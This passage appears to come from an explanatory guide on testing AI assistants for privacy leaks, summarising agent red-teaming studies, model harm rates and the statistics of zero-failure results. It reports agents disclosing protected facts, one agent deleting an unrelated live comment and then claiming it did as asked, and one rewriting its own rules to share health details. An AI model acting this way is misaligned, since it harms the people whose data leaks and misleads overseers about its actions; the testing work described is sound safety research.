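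Some recipients should get only part of a file. The bakery's insurer, for example, may be allowed to see the total wage bill but not Marek's salary. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) separately scores whether an answer reveals more than the recipient is allowed to see, whether the task required the disclosure, and whether the agent completed the task. Separate scores are useful because a reply can help the insurer and still harm Marek.

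Finally, the tester should check the mailboxes, files and accounts directly. In *X-AgentRed*, Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026) don't accept an agent's own claims as evidence that an action was safe or authorised. In one run they describe, an agent told to delete a test item permanently deleted an unrelated comment from a live project, then reported that it had done as asked. The tester should also check agents' internal messages and memory, because El Yagoubi and colleagues found many leaks there that didn't appear in the final answer.

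### What happens when an agent has 914 tools?

Jung and colleagues, most of them at Meta, looked for ordinary requests that end in harm when an agent combines several services. They simulated 30 services with 914 tools. For each tool, a model listed what the tool needs, what it changes and what harm that could do. The software linked two tools if the first could supply something the second needs. It built each chain by starting from a tool that could cause harm and following the links backwards. For each chain, the model wrote a harmless request and circumstances in which carrying it out could hurt someone.

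In one scenario, a user asks the agent to sort out a customer's disputed subscription and send a summary to the billing team, whose chat channel is also open to an outside debt-collection company. The agent gathers the customer's name, address, purchases and refunds and posts them in the channel. The request was reasonable, but the company didn't need most of these details.

Jung and colleagues ran 250 scenarios against each of four models and counted harm only if two judging models both confirmed it.

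| Model | Both judges confirmed harm | At least one judge did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.6% | 28.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 50.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 31.6% | 60.8% |

The software built the scenarios to cause harm and used the results of earlier runs to find more, so these rates don't show how often the models fail in everyday use. The gap between the columns shows how much the rates depend on what counts as harm, although the order of the models stays the same. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the scenarios and simulated the services' responses, which may have raised or lowered its own score.

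A test that stops after one message could miss most of this harm. The judges found evidence of harm from the opening turn in 1.1% of scenarios, compared with 19.2% over the whole exchange. This split is approximate because the judges had read the full record each time.

Wang and Zhang's tasks had no attacker, but the agents had to work with records that contained private facts. Depending on the model, agents disclosed at least one protected fact in 33% to 59% of 389 tasks, with an average of 46.8%. A general instruction to respect privacy lowered the average only to 43.0%, while a second model that checked each outgoing message against the norms of the situation lowered it to 17.8%, with almost no loss of helpfulness. Even with that large improvement, I wouldn't let an assistant send messages freely, because agents still disclosed a protected fact in more than one task in six. Models also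 did all the scoring, and no human has checked it yet.

### What does a clean test prove?

Suppose the drafting assistant gets through 300 trials without a leak. If each message leaks with probability *p*, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − *p*)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%. For *n* trials, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, a paper on early medical trials, gives the bound as

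1 − 0.05^(1/*n*),

or roughly 3/*n*. With 300 trials it is 0.99%. If Ana sends 1,000 messages a month, the test therefore can't exclude about ten leaks a month. The true number may be zero, but she would need about 3,000 clean trials to bring the bound down to one a month.

The calculation assumes that the tester would have noticed a leak. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. If Ana's tester checked only the drafts, they would record a clean result even if a client's name had appeared in a web search.

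The trials must also resemble real use and be independent of each other. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, warns that trials that share a set-up may be correlated, and that the bound doesn't apply if conditions change. If Ana rewords one supplier's question 300 times, she learns little more than she would from one trial.

Olieslagers and colleagues found no clear harm in Fo's 172 trap runs after reading the ten violations that the graders had flagged. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on the rate of clear harm would be 1.7%. But they came from 60 tasks, with up to three runs each. If runs of the same task always turn out alike, the bound is closer to 4.9%.

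A single total can also hide poor results in one condition. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agents' reliability, calls for a few hundred runs in each condition to support a claim of less than 1% damage. If Ana's 300 trials cover ten kinds of recipient equally, each kind gets 30, so the bound for any one kind, such as insurers, is about 9.5%.

Repeating the test until it comes out clean weakens the evidence too. Suppose the true leak rate is 1% and Ana's repairs don't help. Each set of 300 trials then has about a 5% chance of being clean, and the chance that at least one of five sets is clean is about 22%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that estimates an upper bound on the chance of a kind of failure that no trial has shown yet. A developer can check the results after every trial and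 stop when the bound is low enough. The Good–Turing estimate, an older rule of thumb, illustrates the idea. If two kinds of failure each appeared exactly once in 300 trials, the chance that the next trial shows a new kind is roughly 2 in 300.

None of these bounds covers a determined attacker, who can build on earlier attempts. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider a harmful task with four steps, where an agent has failed all ten tests of each step. They calculate with 97.5% confidence that the agent's chance of completing the task stays below 1% for 169 attempts at single steps if every failure sends it back to the start, but for only ten attempts if it keeps its progress. A stranger who coaxes facts out of Ana's assistant keeps every fact, so the lower number is the better guide to that risk.

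Ana can't reasonably run 300 trials herself, because at two minutes each they would take ten hours. The assistant's developer should run the large tests and publish the results, while Ana tries perhaps 20 cases with her own settings. If all 20 are clean, the bound is still 13.9%, but a small test can catch an obvious mistake, such as a connector that opens the wrong folder.

### When to test again and when to disconnect

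A test result applies to one combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions. A new model may handle the same email differently, and the provider may replace the model without Ana doing anything. A new tool can also combine with the old ones. In Jung and colleagues' simulation, each tool had links to an average of 32 others, and they note that adding or changing a tool means checking its links again. Wider permissions or new readers can turn a harmless mistake into a leak, for instance if an outside company joins a chat channel the assistant already uses.

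Some agents change their own instructions. *SEABench* (2026) describes one that wrote itself a rule to share information freely when helping with family arrangements, then put appointment details and health information in a note to a friend. In *Safe Personal RSI*, an assistant with updated instructions drafted a message that disclosed private health details in two of three runs. After the researchers repaired the instructions, it disclosed none in three runs. That is encouraging, but with so few runs, the upper bound on the disclosure rate is still 63%.

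After a small change, Ana can rerun the cases that failed before and add a few new ones. She needs to run the full test when there is a new model or a new way to send data out.

Before she starts to depend on the assistant, she should write down when she would disconnect it. One client's data reaching the wrong person should be enough, and so should an email sent without her approval. Another good reason is that she has stopped reading the drafts. A colleague could test whether she still reads them by planting an obvious error in one draft a week and seeing whether she catches it before sending.

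To disconnect the assistant, Ana has to revoke its access at the mail service and the file store and cancel any timers. She should keep the logs until she has identified and told everyone whose papers it disclosed.
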